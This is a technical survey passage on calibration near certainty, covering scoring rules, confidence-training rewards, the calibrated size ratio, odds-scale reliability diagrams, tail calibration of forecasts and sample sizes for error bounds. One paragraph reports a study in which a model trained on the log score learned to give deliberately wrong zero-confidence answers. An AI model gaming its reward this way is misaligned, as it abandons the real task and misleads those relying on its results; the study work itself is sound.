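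Kalai and colleagues want tests to state explicit confidence thresholds because one model can then score best at every threshold. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model can score best under one penalty and a bolder model under another. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches a model to answer only above one fixed confidence threshold, so it gives only one trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

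### Proper scores as mixtures of thresholds

Averaging over many thresholds removes the need to choose one. Consider again the users who accept every answer with confidence of at least t, at a loss of t for each wrong answer accepted and 1 − t for each right one rejected. Let v(t) be the weight given to users with threshold t. A wrong answer at confidence c harms everyone whose threshold is at or below c, and a right answer harms everyone whose threshold is above it. The total penalties are

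wrong answer: ∫ t × v(t) dt, from 0 to c;
right answer: ∫ (1 − t) × v(t) dt, from c to 1.

With v(t) = 2 for every threshold, these integrals give c² and (1 − c)², which is the Brier score. With v(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), they give −ln(1 − c) and −ln c, which is the log score. The Brier score thus weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights users with a threshold of 0.99 about 25 times as heavily as those with a threshold of 0.5. Schervish proved the general version of this result in 1989. Rossellini and colleagues use it to extend their guarantee for the cutoff calibration error from threshold decisions to bounded proper scores.

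Two papers have built training rewards in this way from the penalty of Kalai and colleagues. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the penalty over a distribution of thresholds and shows that the result is strictly proper if every threshold has some weight. Putting most of the weight near 0 and 1 gives a reward similar to the log score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, also consider equal weights, which give a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This reward behaves like the Brier score at low confidence and like the log score near certainty. If the true probability is 0.90, reporting 0.99 lowers the expected reward by more than five times as much as reporting 0.81, whereas the Brier score penalises the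 two errors equally.

An analyst who only cares about confident answers can put all the weight on thresholds near 1. For example, let v(t) be 10 for thresholds above 0.9 and zero below. At a confidence of 0.9 or higher, the penalty is 5(c² − 0.81) for a wrong answer and 5(1 − c)² for a right one. Below 0.9, the penalty is zero for a wrong answer and 0.05 for a right one. In the example evaluation, 96% of this score's calibration loss comes from answers given with 0.995 confidence.

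Unlike the error rates in the previous section, this score doesn't reward a model for avoiding high confidence. The model's 2,000 answers with confidence above 0.9 have a total penalty of 99.3. Capping their confidence at 0.89 lowers the penalty to 93.2, because the cap removes the false claims of near certainty. Setting the confidences in the two groups to their true accuracies, 0.94 and 0.90, lowers it more, to 80.4. For a calibrated model with the same original confidences, the cap would raise the penalty from 57.9 to 95.9. The score is still proper, but not strictly proper, because it scores a report of 0.6 the same as one of 0.8.

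### When the score becomes a training target

A proper score rewards honest confidence regardless of whether the answer is good, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero gets a perfect score. Tan and colleagues showed that models learn to exploit this by training a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on mathematics problems. The model solved 95% of the easy problems when trained with a reward for correct answers alone, but only 0.01% when trained with the log score alone.

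Adding a point for each right answer doesn't always fix this. When a model has a probability p of being right and reports it honestly, one point plus the log score gives an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

With the log score, the expected reward is negative when p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is below about 0.65. On harder questions, the model therefore gets a higher reward by giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence. On a reading task with some of the sources removed, accuracy on the easy questions fell from 63% to 20%. With the Brier score, the expected reward is p², which is never negative, and accuracy on the easy questions stayed at 63%.

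Tan and colleagues also found that a smaller log penalty avoids the problem in practice. The equal-weights reward should be safe, and it mostly was, but on one mathematics set the model trained with it had 33% accuracy on easy problems, compared with 53% for the model trained only on correctness. Heavy penalties near certainty can therefore reduce accuracy even when the incentives are right.

### The calibrated size ratio

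Martin-Maroto and colleagues designed a measure that grows faster near certainty than the log score. The calibrated size ratio, or CSR, divides each error by the chance of error that the model stated:

CSR = (1/N) × Σ 1/(1 − c), summed over the wrong answers.

An error at 0.9 counts as 10, one at 0.99 as 100 and one at 0.999 as 1,000. Right answers count as zero.

Under calibration, the expected value is 1. An answer at confidence c is wrong with probability 1 − c, and a wrong answer adds 1/(1 − c) to the sum. Each answer therefore adds (1 − c) × 1/(1 − c) = 1 on average, whatever its confidence, so the expected average over N answers is also 1. This holds only if every confidence is below 1.

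For a model with distinct confidence groups, the CSR is the average ratio of the actual error rate to the rate implied by the model's confidence, weighted by each group's share of the answers. In the example evaluation, the five lower groups contribute 0.98, close to the 0.96 expected from a calibrated model. The group at 0.995 has 20 times its implied error rate and 4% of the answers, so it contributes 0.80 instead of 0.04, bringing the CSR to 1.78. Martin-Maroto and colleagues interpret this to mean that a calibrated model would be expected to make these errors in a test 1.78 times as large, with 17,800 answers instead of 10,000.

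Chance alone moves the CSR away from 1. The contribution of one answer has a variance of c(1 − c)/(1 − c)² = c/(1 − c), so the standard deviation of the CSR under calibration is

σ = √(Σ c/(1 − c)) / N, summed over all answers.

For the example evaluation, σ = √138,508 / 10,000 = 0.037. The z-score, the distance from 1 in standard deviations, is 0.78 / 0.037 = 21. By contrast, the model's cutoff calibration error was no higher than is typical for a calibrated model.

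Martin-Maroto and colleagues use the normal distribution to convert the z-score into a "risk probability", which is one minus the one-sided p-value. A value of 99% means that a calibrated model would produce a CSR at least that high about 1% of the time, not that there is a 99% chance the model is overconfident.

The normal distribution is also a poor fit when a few rare errors dominate the sum. In simulations with calibrated confidences, the CSR was more than one standard deviation above 1 in 9.8% of runs, compared with 15.9% under a normal distribution. With 100 answers, it was more than three standard deviations above 1 in 0.7% of runs, about five times the rate under a normal distribution. In one set of simulations with confidences as high as 0.999999, the average CSR over 100 tests of 100 answers each was 0.48, because the rare errors that would have brought it up to 1 never occurred.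 A low CSR in a small test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling near certainty

Martin-Maroto and colleagues then tested the CSR on 15 real datasets, including medical records, credit defaults and images. They trained a classifier on each dataset with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and measured its confidences before and after recalibration. They recalibrated with either Platt scaling (the S-shaped curve described earlier) or isotonic regression, which fits a staircase that never goes down. Isotonic regression sorts held-out answers by confidence, groups them into steps and replaces every confidence in a step with the fraction of that step's answers that were right.

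| Confidences | CSR more than 1σ above 1 | CSR more than 3σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| After isotonic regression | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| After Platt scaling | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The wine quality dataset has identical results in all three rows, so recalibration evidently had no effect there. Without this dataset, the counts in the first column are 5, 10 and 2 out of 14, and their order is the same.

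Isotonic regression does badly because it can assign a confidence of exactly 1. If the most confident held-out answer is right, the top step includes every answer ranked above the first error, so all its answers are right and its value is 1. If each of the most confident answers has a 99.5% chance of being right, the step will include about 200 answers on average, and one in 200 new answers that fall in it will be wrong, although the stated error rate is zero. The S-shaped curve in Platt scaling approaches 1 without reaching it.

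Yet Rossellini and colleagues prove a guarantee for isotonic regression that Platt scaling lacks. With n held-out answers and probability at least 1 − δ, the cutoff calibration error after isotonic regression is at most

(30 + 2√(2 log(2/δ))) / √n,

for any original model and any distribution of questions. The limit is loose, at 0.35 for 10,000 answers and δ = 0.05, but it shrinks towards zero as n grows. For Platt scaling, they construct a case in which the confidences stay miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because no S-shaped curve fits the true pattern.

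Both results hold because the measures count errors differently. On the answers used for fitting, the mean confidence in every step of the staircase equals its accuracy, so the cutoff error is zero. Mean confidence and accuracy will differ somewhat on new answers. However, a wrong answer at confidence 1 can add at most 1/N to the cutoff error, while it makes the CSR infinite.

On the Adult Income dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, isotonic regression lowered the ECE from 3.0 to 1.2 points but raised the CSR from 0.95 to 33,202. The reported figures imply that about 3,200 answers received a confidence of 1 and that five of them were wrong. Those answers were 99.8% accurate, which would satisfy most users. The method was wrong to claim certainty, but a slightly lower confidence of 0.998 would have implied about six errors, and the CSR would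 have shown no problem.

### Where heavy penalties mislead

The log score and the CSR are both infinite if a single answer at confidence 1 is wrong. Such errors are common in current models. When Jev judged other models' answers, for example, about 51 of its 4,850 verdicts had a confidence of 1 and were wrong according to the labels.

The usual remedy is to clip the confidences, which means replacing any value above a limit with the limit. The result then depends on the limit. Those 51 errors add 10.5 to Jev's CSR if we clip its confidences at 0.999, and 105 if we clip at 0.9999. Their contribution to the log score rises much less, from 0.073 to 0.097. Martin-Maroto and colleagues clipped at 1 − 10⁻⁸, so a single wrong answer among 154 gave one dataset a CSR of about 650,000. With a limit of 1 − 10⁻⁶ it would have been about 6,500. They found that the limit seems to have little effect on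 the risk probability as long as it is close enough to 1, but in such cases neither the CSR nor its average over several datasets means much. Papers should report the limit and the number of errors at or above it.

Heavy penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. In a test of 10,000 questions, if the key marks a right answer given with 0.9999 confidence as wrong, the CSR rises by 1, which is as much as the whole test would contribute if the confidences were calibrated. The same mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the Brier score.

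The CSR can also hide overconfidence by averaging it with underconfidence. Suppose a model gives 4% of its answers with 0.995 confidence and gets 90% of them right, as in the example evaluation, but gives the rest with 0.85 confidence and gets 96.9% right. The first group contributes 0.80 to the CSR and the second 0.20, so the CSR is 1. Computing the CSR only for answers above a confidence threshold chosen in advance avoids this. In the example evaluation, it is 5.0 for answers above 0.9 and 20 for those above 0.99, with z-scores of 24 and 27.

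A CSR of 1 doesn't make the confidences useful, either, since a model that always reports its overall accuracy has a CSR of 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore pair CSR with confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of total stated confidence that went to right answers. In the example evaluation this is 80.3%, slightly above the ordinary accuracy of 78.5%. Confidence-weighted accuracy can't detect overconfidence on its own, since isotonic regression had the highest average value in their tests.

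### Measures that show the direction

Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, start from the view that overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence and that a measure should distinguish them. Their entropic calibration difference is the actual average log penalty minus the one the model's own confidences imply. For a right-or-wrong outcome, it is

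(1/N) × Σ (c − Y) × ln(c/(1 − c)),

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is zero on average for a calibrated model, positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence (for confidences above one half). Each gap is multiplied by the log of the odds, which is 0.2 at a confidence of 0.55 and 5.3 at 0.995.

For the example evaluation, the measure is +0.022, and 92% of that comes from the answers at 0.995. Its standard deviation under calibration is about 0.005, so the z-score is 4.3. This is clear evidence of overconfidence. It is much weaker than the CSR's evidence, but the measure depends less on any single error. The measure still has no upper limit, and underconfident answers can still cancel overconfident ones.

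Berta and colleagues measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately so that the two don't cancel out. They prove that the average absolute gap equals the sum of these two parts. In the example evaluation, the ECE of 0.89 points consists of 0.54 points of overconfidence, all at confidences above 0.9, and 0.35 points of underconfidence, all at confidences of 0.75 and below. The split doesn't give confident errors extra weight, but the method also works with weighted gaps, so an analyst can combine splitting with weighting.

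## Measuring reliability close to certainty

In 1977, decades before anyone measured the confidence of language models, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a series of experiments on how often people are wrong when they feel sure. In the first, 361 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave each answer a probability of being right, from 0.5 to 1. The researchers then looked only at the answers given a probability of exactly 1. People got 70% to 85% of these right, according to Plous in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

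Some people may say "100%" when they only mean "very likely", so the second experiment used odds, which have no upper limit. For 106 pairs of causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning, 66 people picked the more common one and stated the odds that they were right. Up to about 3:1, the odds matched their accuracy fairly well. Beyond that, the odds grew much faster than the accuracy:

| Stated odds | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap (points) | Odds that fit the accuracy | Actual error / promised error |
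|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 0.990 | 73% | 26 | 2.7:1 | 27 |
| 1,000:1 | 0.999 | 81% | 19 | 4.3:1 | 190 |
| 1,000,000:1 | 0.999999 | 90% | 10 | 9:1 | 100,000 |

In the third experiment, participants first had a 20-minute lesson on odds and calibration. They were still far too confident, giving odds of 1,000:1 when about 5:1 would have been right. In the fourth, the researchers offered bets on answers that people had rated 50:1 or better. Of 42 people, 39 were willing to play, though they would have lost more than $140 in total. The researchers then ran the bets for real with 13 people, who were wrong on 12% of such answers, when the error rate at those odds should be at most 2%.

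Carelessness and confusion about odds therefore don't explain the result. The last row of the table still needs some caution, because people have little practice telling a thousand to one from a million to one. The ratio of 100,000 partly reflects how freely people pick large numbers, so the fitting odds of 9:1 are more informative.

### Redrawing the reliability diagram

On an ordinary reliability diagram 10 cm wide, all three points in the table lie within 1 mm of the right-hand edge. They are 26, 19 and 10 percentage points below the diagonal. The gap shrinks as people become more certain because accuracy rises a little while confidence has almost no room left to rise, and this makes calibration seem to improve.

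A diagram drawn in odds avoids this. It takes five steps:

1. Split the top of the confidence scale at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and further if there are enough answers. The lowest promised error in each bin is then a tenth of that in the bin before.
2. Compute the mean confidence and the accuracy in each bin, and convert both to odds by dividing each number by one minus itself. A confidence of 0.99 becomes 99:1.
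3. Plot the odds from the accuracy against the odds from the confidence, with logarithmic scales, so that 10:1, 100:1 and 1,000:1 are equally far apart. The axes now show log-odds, and a calibrated model's points still lie on the diagonal.
4. Label every point with its number of answers and errors, and draw an interval around the accuracy.
5. Give the answers at exactly 100% a separate mark at the edge, with their own counts. Their odds are infinite, so they have no place on the scale.

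The averaging in step 2 has to come before the conversion to log-odds. Suppose a bin holds equal numbers of answers at 0.90 and 0.99 from a calibrated model. The mean confidence is 0.945, which matches the accuracy and corresponds to odds of about 17:1. Averaging the log-odds instead gives odds of about 30:1, so the model would look overconfident when it isn't.

The 1977 results look different in this form. The stated odds rise by a factor of 10,000 from the first row to the last, while the actual odds rise only from 2.7:1 to 9:1. On average, the actual odds increase by about a third for each tenfold increase in the stated odds. People's extreme odds were somewhat informative, since higher odds went with higher accuracy, but their scale was badly wrong.

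These are the values for the example evaluation, with exact binomial intervals, which the next section explains:

| Confidence | Answers | Stated odds | Actual odds | Promised error | Actual error | 95% interval for the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1,000 | 1.2:1 | 1.3:1 | 45% | 44% | 40.9–47.1% |
| 0.65 | 1,500 | 1.9:1 | 1.9:1 | 35% | 35% | 32.6–37.5% |
| 0.75 | 2,500 | 3.0:1 | 3.2:1 | 25% | 24% | 22.3–25.7% |
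| 0.85 | 3,000 | 5.7:1 | 5.7:1 | 15% | 15% | 13.7–16.3% |
| 0.95 | 1,600 | 19:1 | 15.7:1 | 5% | 6% | 4.9–7.3% |
| 0.995 | 400 | 199:1 | 9:1 | 0.5% | 10% | 7.2–13.4% |

The first five points are on or very close to the diagonal. The last is far below it, with stated odds of 199:1 but actual odds of 9:1. The interval for the actual odds runs from about 6.5:1 to 13:1, so chance can't explain the difference. At 0.95, the interval just includes the expected 5% error rate, so the 16 excess errors there could be due to chance.

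Changing the axes helps much less if the bins stay the same. With ten equal bins, the answers at 0.95 and 0.995 are plotted as one point, with stated odds of 23:1 and actual odds of 14:1, which looks like mild overconfidence.

### Plotting promised against actual errors

A plot of error rates can show the same data, with promised error on the horizontal axis and actual error on the vertical axis, again on logarithmic scales. A point's height above the diagonal shows the ratio of actual to promised error, introduced in the section on thresholds. In the example evaluation, the group at 0.995 has a promised error of 0.5% and an actual error of 10%, which puts it a factor of 20 above the diagonal.

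Most people find error rates easier to read than odds, and the two plots have nearly the same shape close to certainty. Odds are better when the predictions run from 0 to 1, as in forecasts of whether it will rain, because an odds plot stretches both ends of the scale equally, while an error plot stretches only one.

Both plots magnify noise along with real errors. If a calibrated model gives 400 answers at 0.995, it should make 2 errors on average. With 1 error its observed odds are 399:1, and with 4 they are 99:1. In about 13% of such tests it makes none, and the point falls off the scale. The plot should then show only the limit of the interval, with an arrow.

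The textbook confidence interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, has zero width when there are no errors. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that with accuracy near 1 and fewer than 50 answers, some types of 95% interval often contain the true value less than 90% of the time, and occasionally only about 60%. The Clopper–Pearson interval (the exact one used above), the Wilson interval and the Agresti–Coull interval all perform well.

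*Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) proposed consistency bars, which show where a reliable forecaster's points would usually fall. In the simplest version, an analyst simulates the test many times, marking each answer right with a probability equal to its stated confidence, and records the range of accuracies in each bin. In the example evaluation, a calibrated model would make between about 63 and 97 errors at 0.95 in 95% of tests, and the tested model made 96. At 0.995, a calibrated model would make at most 5 errors in about 98% of tests, but the tested model made 40. A consistency bar shows directly whether the results are compatible with the stated confidence, unlike an interval around the accuracy, which shows the range of error rates the data allow.

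### Tail calibration of forecasts of quantities

Some experts do much better than the people in the 1977 experiments. Plous cites evidence that bridge players, bookmakers and US weather forecasters, who all get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence. But extreme weather is rare, so even forecasters get little feedback on it. Statisticians have developed a separate test for such cases, called tail calibration. Here "tail" means extreme outcomes, such as record rainfall, not extreme confidence.

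The test applies to forecasts that give a whole distribution for a quantity. Let F(y) be the forecast probability that tomorrow's rainfall is at most y. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, choose a high threshold t and check two things. The first is whether extremes occur as often as forecast. They measure this with the occurrence ratio,

(number of outcomes above t) / Σ (1 − F(t)),

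where the sum runs over all the forecasts. A ratio above 1 means that extremes happen more often than forecast. It is the ratio of actual to promised error applied to a different kind of event.

The second check is whether the extremes are as large as forecast. For each outcome y above t, the researchers compute

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 15 mm of rain and a 4% chance of more than 20 mm. If 20 mm falls, z is (0.96 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.6, because the forecast implied a 60% chance that rainfall would be no more than 20 mm if it exceeded 15 mm. With correct forecasts, the z values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Formally, Allen and colleagues require both conditions to hold in the limit as t approaches the highest possible outcome, but in practice they check a few high thresholds.

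A forecaster can pass either check and fail the other. For example, if a forecaster doubles the true probability of exceeding every level above some threshold, extremes occur half as often as forecast, but the forecast distribution of their sizes, given that they occur, is correct.

### Why ordinary calibration is not enough

The usual calibration test for quantities checks whether outcomes fall below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 90th percentile 90% of the time, and so on. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who passes this test but fails badly on extremes.

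In one example, a water level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 metre above a mark. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin. On heads, the forecast is that the level is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and on tails, anywhere from 0 to 2. The forecast's 90th percentile is 0.8 on heads, which the water exceeds 20% of the time, and 1.8 on tails, which it never exceeds. Averaged over both, the water exceeds the forecast's 90th percentile the correct 10% of the time, and the errors cancel in the same way at every percentile.

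The water exceeds a threshold of 0.9 metres 10% of the time. The forecast probability is 5% on heads and 55% on tails, or 30% on average, so the occurrence ratio is 0.33. At a threshold of 0.99 metres, the ratio falls to 0.04. The forecaster looks perfect on the usual test even though it predicts far too many extremes.

The test misses this because it pools all the forecasts, much as a wide bin merges overconfident and underconfident answers. Looking only at the days with tails would expose the problem. Allen and colleagues prove that calibration does imply tail calibration if outcomes follow each forecast distribution whenever the forecaster issues it. Calibration for right-or-wrong answers is defined in this stricter way, because it requires the correct accuracy at each confidence. A perfectly calibrated model is therefore also calibrated near certainty, and the difficulty for such answers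 is measuring calibration there.

Real forecasts show the same weakness. Allen and colleagues compared methods for correcting rainfall forecasts at 112 European stations, using 81,548 forecasts. One method assumed that rainfall follows a logistic distribution, and another used a distribution designed for extremes. Both appeared well calibrated overall, and the logistic method's average score was about 1% better. But its forecasts were badly wrong for heavy rain because its tail was too thin. The other method did much better there, although statistical tests still rejected the calibration of its severity forecasts at thresholds of 5 and 10 mm.

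Choosing a better score wouldn't solve this. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that, for any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Allen and colleagues extended the proof to combinations of several scores.

The error can also go in either direction. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, evaluated three-day temperature forecasts for 2022 over land. Record heat was 48% more common than Europe's leading physics-based system had forecast. A standard statistical correction made the forecasts look well calibrated overall, but records then occurred only 72% as often as forecast. For Google's WeatherNext2, an AI model, records occurred 97% as often as forecast.

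### Training for the tail

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried to correct the problem during training. Their baseline models minimize the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the Brier score for "the outcome is at most z" added up over every value of z. To this they added either a penalty for tail miscalibration or a weighted CRPS that counts only values of z above the threshold. The penalty combines the occurrence ratio and the z values into a single distance from perfect tail calibration.

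They tested both on three-day-ahead forecasts of UK wind speed, with a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of observations exceeded. The table shows changes from the baseline for one penalty strength.

| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | 65% better | 187% worse | 4.8% worse |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | 45% better | 14% worse | 0.1% worse |
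| Neural network, fixed distribution shape | Tail penalty | 2% better | 16% worse | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network, fixed distribution shape | Weighted CRPS | 49% better | 10% better | 0.1% worse |
| Generative neural network | Tail penalty | 57% better | 42% worse | 1.0% worse |
| Generative neural network | Weighted CRPS | 49% better | 1% better | 0.2% worse |

The 187% change is small in absolute terms; the percentage is large because the linear model was already well calibrated overall. The absolute improvement in the tail was bigger than the loss elsewhere. Even so, the weighted CRPS seems the better choice, because it gave 45% to 49% improvements in the tail with almost no loss of accuracy.

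Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues also trained each neural network 100 times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. Overall calibration and the CRPS barely varied between runs, but tail calibration varied more, ranging from reasonably good to very poor for the network with a fixed distribution shape. When developers choose among such models by average score, the quality of the extreme forecasts therefore depends on chance.

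This theory's frequency check also works for right-or-wrong answers, because confident errors are rare events and the stated confidence implies how often they should occur. The size check requires errors of different sizes, so it can't be used when answers are only marked right or wrong.

### Intervals at 95% and 99%

Size comes back when the answer is a number and the model gives a range for it. A 99% interval is a claim at 0.99 confidence that the true value lies inside the range, so it can go on the same plots as any other confident answer. The measure is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. (Elsewhere, coverage means the share of answers above a threshold.)

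People are overconfident when they give intervals they are nearly certain of. In a 1982 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, cited by Plous, people's 98% intervals missed the true value in 32% of nearly 15,000 judgments. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found similar overconfidence in small language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The models gave ranges in powers of ten for 500 estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Their 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time on average.

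| Source of the intervals | Stated level | Coverage | Actual misses / promised misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1982 review | 98% | 68% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini, estimation questions | 90% | 63% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, estimation questions | 95% | 59% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, estimation questions | 99% | 64% | 36 |

GPT-4o mini's coverage hardly changes with the requested level, so nearly all of the increase in the last column comes from the change in the requested level itself. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the model bases each response on only part of its own distribution, containing a share β of the probability, and treats that part as the whole. Coverage would then be β times the requested level. With β at 0.65, that gives about 59%, 62% and 64%, which roughly fits the results. But a simpler explanation fits equally well, in which the model gives much the same interval whatever level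 the prompt requests.

Newer and larger models still produce intervals that are too narrow, though the tests stop at 95%. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1%. For the three models they tested at several levels, the shortfall in coverage grew as the level rose from 80% to 95%. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), no model's 95% intervals covered more than 44% of the true values, and the intervals had to be two to five times as wide to reach 95% coverage. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse data, 95% intervals from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covered 46% of the true values. Many of the intervals that missed in that test were in roughly the right place but too narrow, and the typical one needed to be 2.7 times as wide.

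A model can get high coverage just by giving enormous ranges, so both Epstein and colleagues and Qin and Andriushchenko also use the Winkler score, a proper score that adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing the true value. For a stated level of 1 − α, the penalty is 2/α times the distance by which the interval misses. The multiplier is 20 for a 90% interval and 200 for a 99% interval, so at 99% the penalty is small for a near miss but very large for a wild one.

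Epstein and colleagues could restore the stated coverage without changing the models. They measured how far each true value lay outside its interval on questions with known answers, then widened every new interval at both ends by a high percentile of those distances. This method, conformal prediction, guarantees the stated coverage on average over new questions of the same kind, but not for any particular type of question. At 99% coverage, it also depends on very few cases. With 500 known answers, the fifth-largest distance determines how much to widen every interval.

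## How many test questions a claim about high-confidence answers needs

A reliable model makes few errors when it is nearly certain, so a test needs many high-confidence answers before a lack of errors is good evidence of reliability. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.99 confidence and gets all of them right. If its true error rate on such answers were 3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. The perfect result rules out error rates well above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

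### The exact binomial bound

Clopper and Pearson turned this reasoning into a general method in 1934. Suppose k of n answers above a threshold are wrong. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value U at which k or fewer errors would occur exactly 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. At any higher error rate, so few errors would be even less likely. In at least 95% of tests, the true error rate is no higher than U.

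Software computes U as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *RubricWorld* (2026) uses these bounds to decide whether to accept changes to an automatic grader's instructions. It points out that the beta distribution is only a way to compute the bounds, not an assumption about which rates are likely. In the example evaluation, 40 of the 400 answers at 0.995 are wrong, so U is 12.8%.

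With no errors, only the first term of the sum remains:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

To show that the error rate is at most p, we therefore need n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) answers, all of them correct. The table also gives the number of answers needed when a test has one or two errors.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate at most 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
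| Error rate at most 0.5% | 598 | about 950 | about 1,260 |
| Error rate at most 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |

Analysts have to choose the row and the number of answers before the test. If they keep adding questions until the result passes, the 95% no longer holds.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses these numbers to test whether a model can read every event in a very long input. With no errors on 299 inputs, the lower bound on the model's success rate is just above 99%. One failure would reduce it to 98.4%. Each input holds about 43,700 events, but the paper counts it as one trial because errors within an input may have a common cause. For the same reason, ten rewordings of one question shouldn't count as ten questions.

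It is much easier to show that a model is overconfident than to show that it isn't. If all 400 answers at 0.995 in the example evaluation had been right, U would be 0.75%, which is still too high to confirm the 0.5% error rate that this confidence implies. But three errors in the first 100 answers would already be strong evidence that the error rate is higher than 0.5%, because a calibrated model would make three or more in only 1.4% of such tests.

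Many safety tests are too small to support claims about rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful outputs. A model that produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT set. A perfect result on the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, gives an upper bound of 0.14%, or about one in 700, on the rate of harmful outputs.

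### Good models often fail to qualify

The zero-error numbers are minimums, and a model's true error rate must be well below the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of answering 299 questions without a mistake. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the test would need about 1,900 answers and would have to allow up to 12 errors.

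The number of answers needed grows very quickly as the true error rate approaches the claimed limit. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many answers a test needs for an 80% chance of showing that the error rate is at most 10%. A single group of answers with a true error rate of 5% needs 179. Supporting the same claim for 50 groups at once takes 450 answers per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

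The number rises from 179 to 450 because many claims must hold together. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that separate 95% bounds don't give a joint 95% guarantee. With 20 separate bounds, we should expect up to one to be too low. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a wrong bound by the number of claims. To claim at most 1% error for each of 20 groups, we then need 597 flawless answers per group instead of 299.

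### From confident answers to test questions

All these numbers are counts of answers above the threshold, so the number of questions needed depends on coverage. If 4% of answers reach the tail, as in the example evaluation, showing an error rate of at most 0.5% takes 598 / 0.04, or about 15,000 questions. Showing a rate of at most 0.1% takes about 75,000. The number of answers that reach the tail also varies by chance, so being 95% sure of getting 598 takes about 16,000 questions.

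GPT-6 Sol gave 93.2% of its medical answers with a confidence of 0.9 or higher, so about 640 questions would be enough for the 0.5% claim at that threshold. Claude Opus 5.5 was that confident in only 1.9% of its *EarthRecord* runs, so the same claim would require more than 31,000 questions.

Most of these questions don't need an answer key. An analyst can run the model on 15,000 questions, keep the 600 or so confident answers and pay experts to judge only those. This is valid because the analyst selects answers by confidence, not correctness. The analyst still has to find 15,000 realistic questions, but that is usually cheaper than having experts answer them all.

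### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key limit what a test can measure. Suppose 1% of the keys are wrong and a model gets all of its 400 most confident answers right. The test will still mark about four of them wrong. That is a measured error rate of 1%, twice the 0.5% implied by a confidence of 0.995, with an upper bound of about 2.3%. The model would have only about one chance in 400 of getting through 598 answers with none marked wrong. Adding questions doesn't help, because the measured error rate settles at 1%.

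Correcting the answer key for one question can change how many questions a test needs. In *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a general practitioner in Melbourne wrote 142 questions on Australian clinical rules to find out whether the best model's accuracy was above or below 95%. Correcting one answer that followed an outdated guideline raised the estimated number of questions needed to decide this from about 205 to 350. One more right answer for the best model would have roughly that effect, because it would bring the model's accuracy closer to 95%, and a smaller difference takes more questions to detect.

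One way to deal with wrong answer keys is to re-check them wherever a model seems to have made a confident error. There are few such cases, and each check either reveals a wrong key or confirms a serious mistake. But checking only these cases biases the estimated error rate downwards, because when the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the test marks it as right and it is never re-checked.

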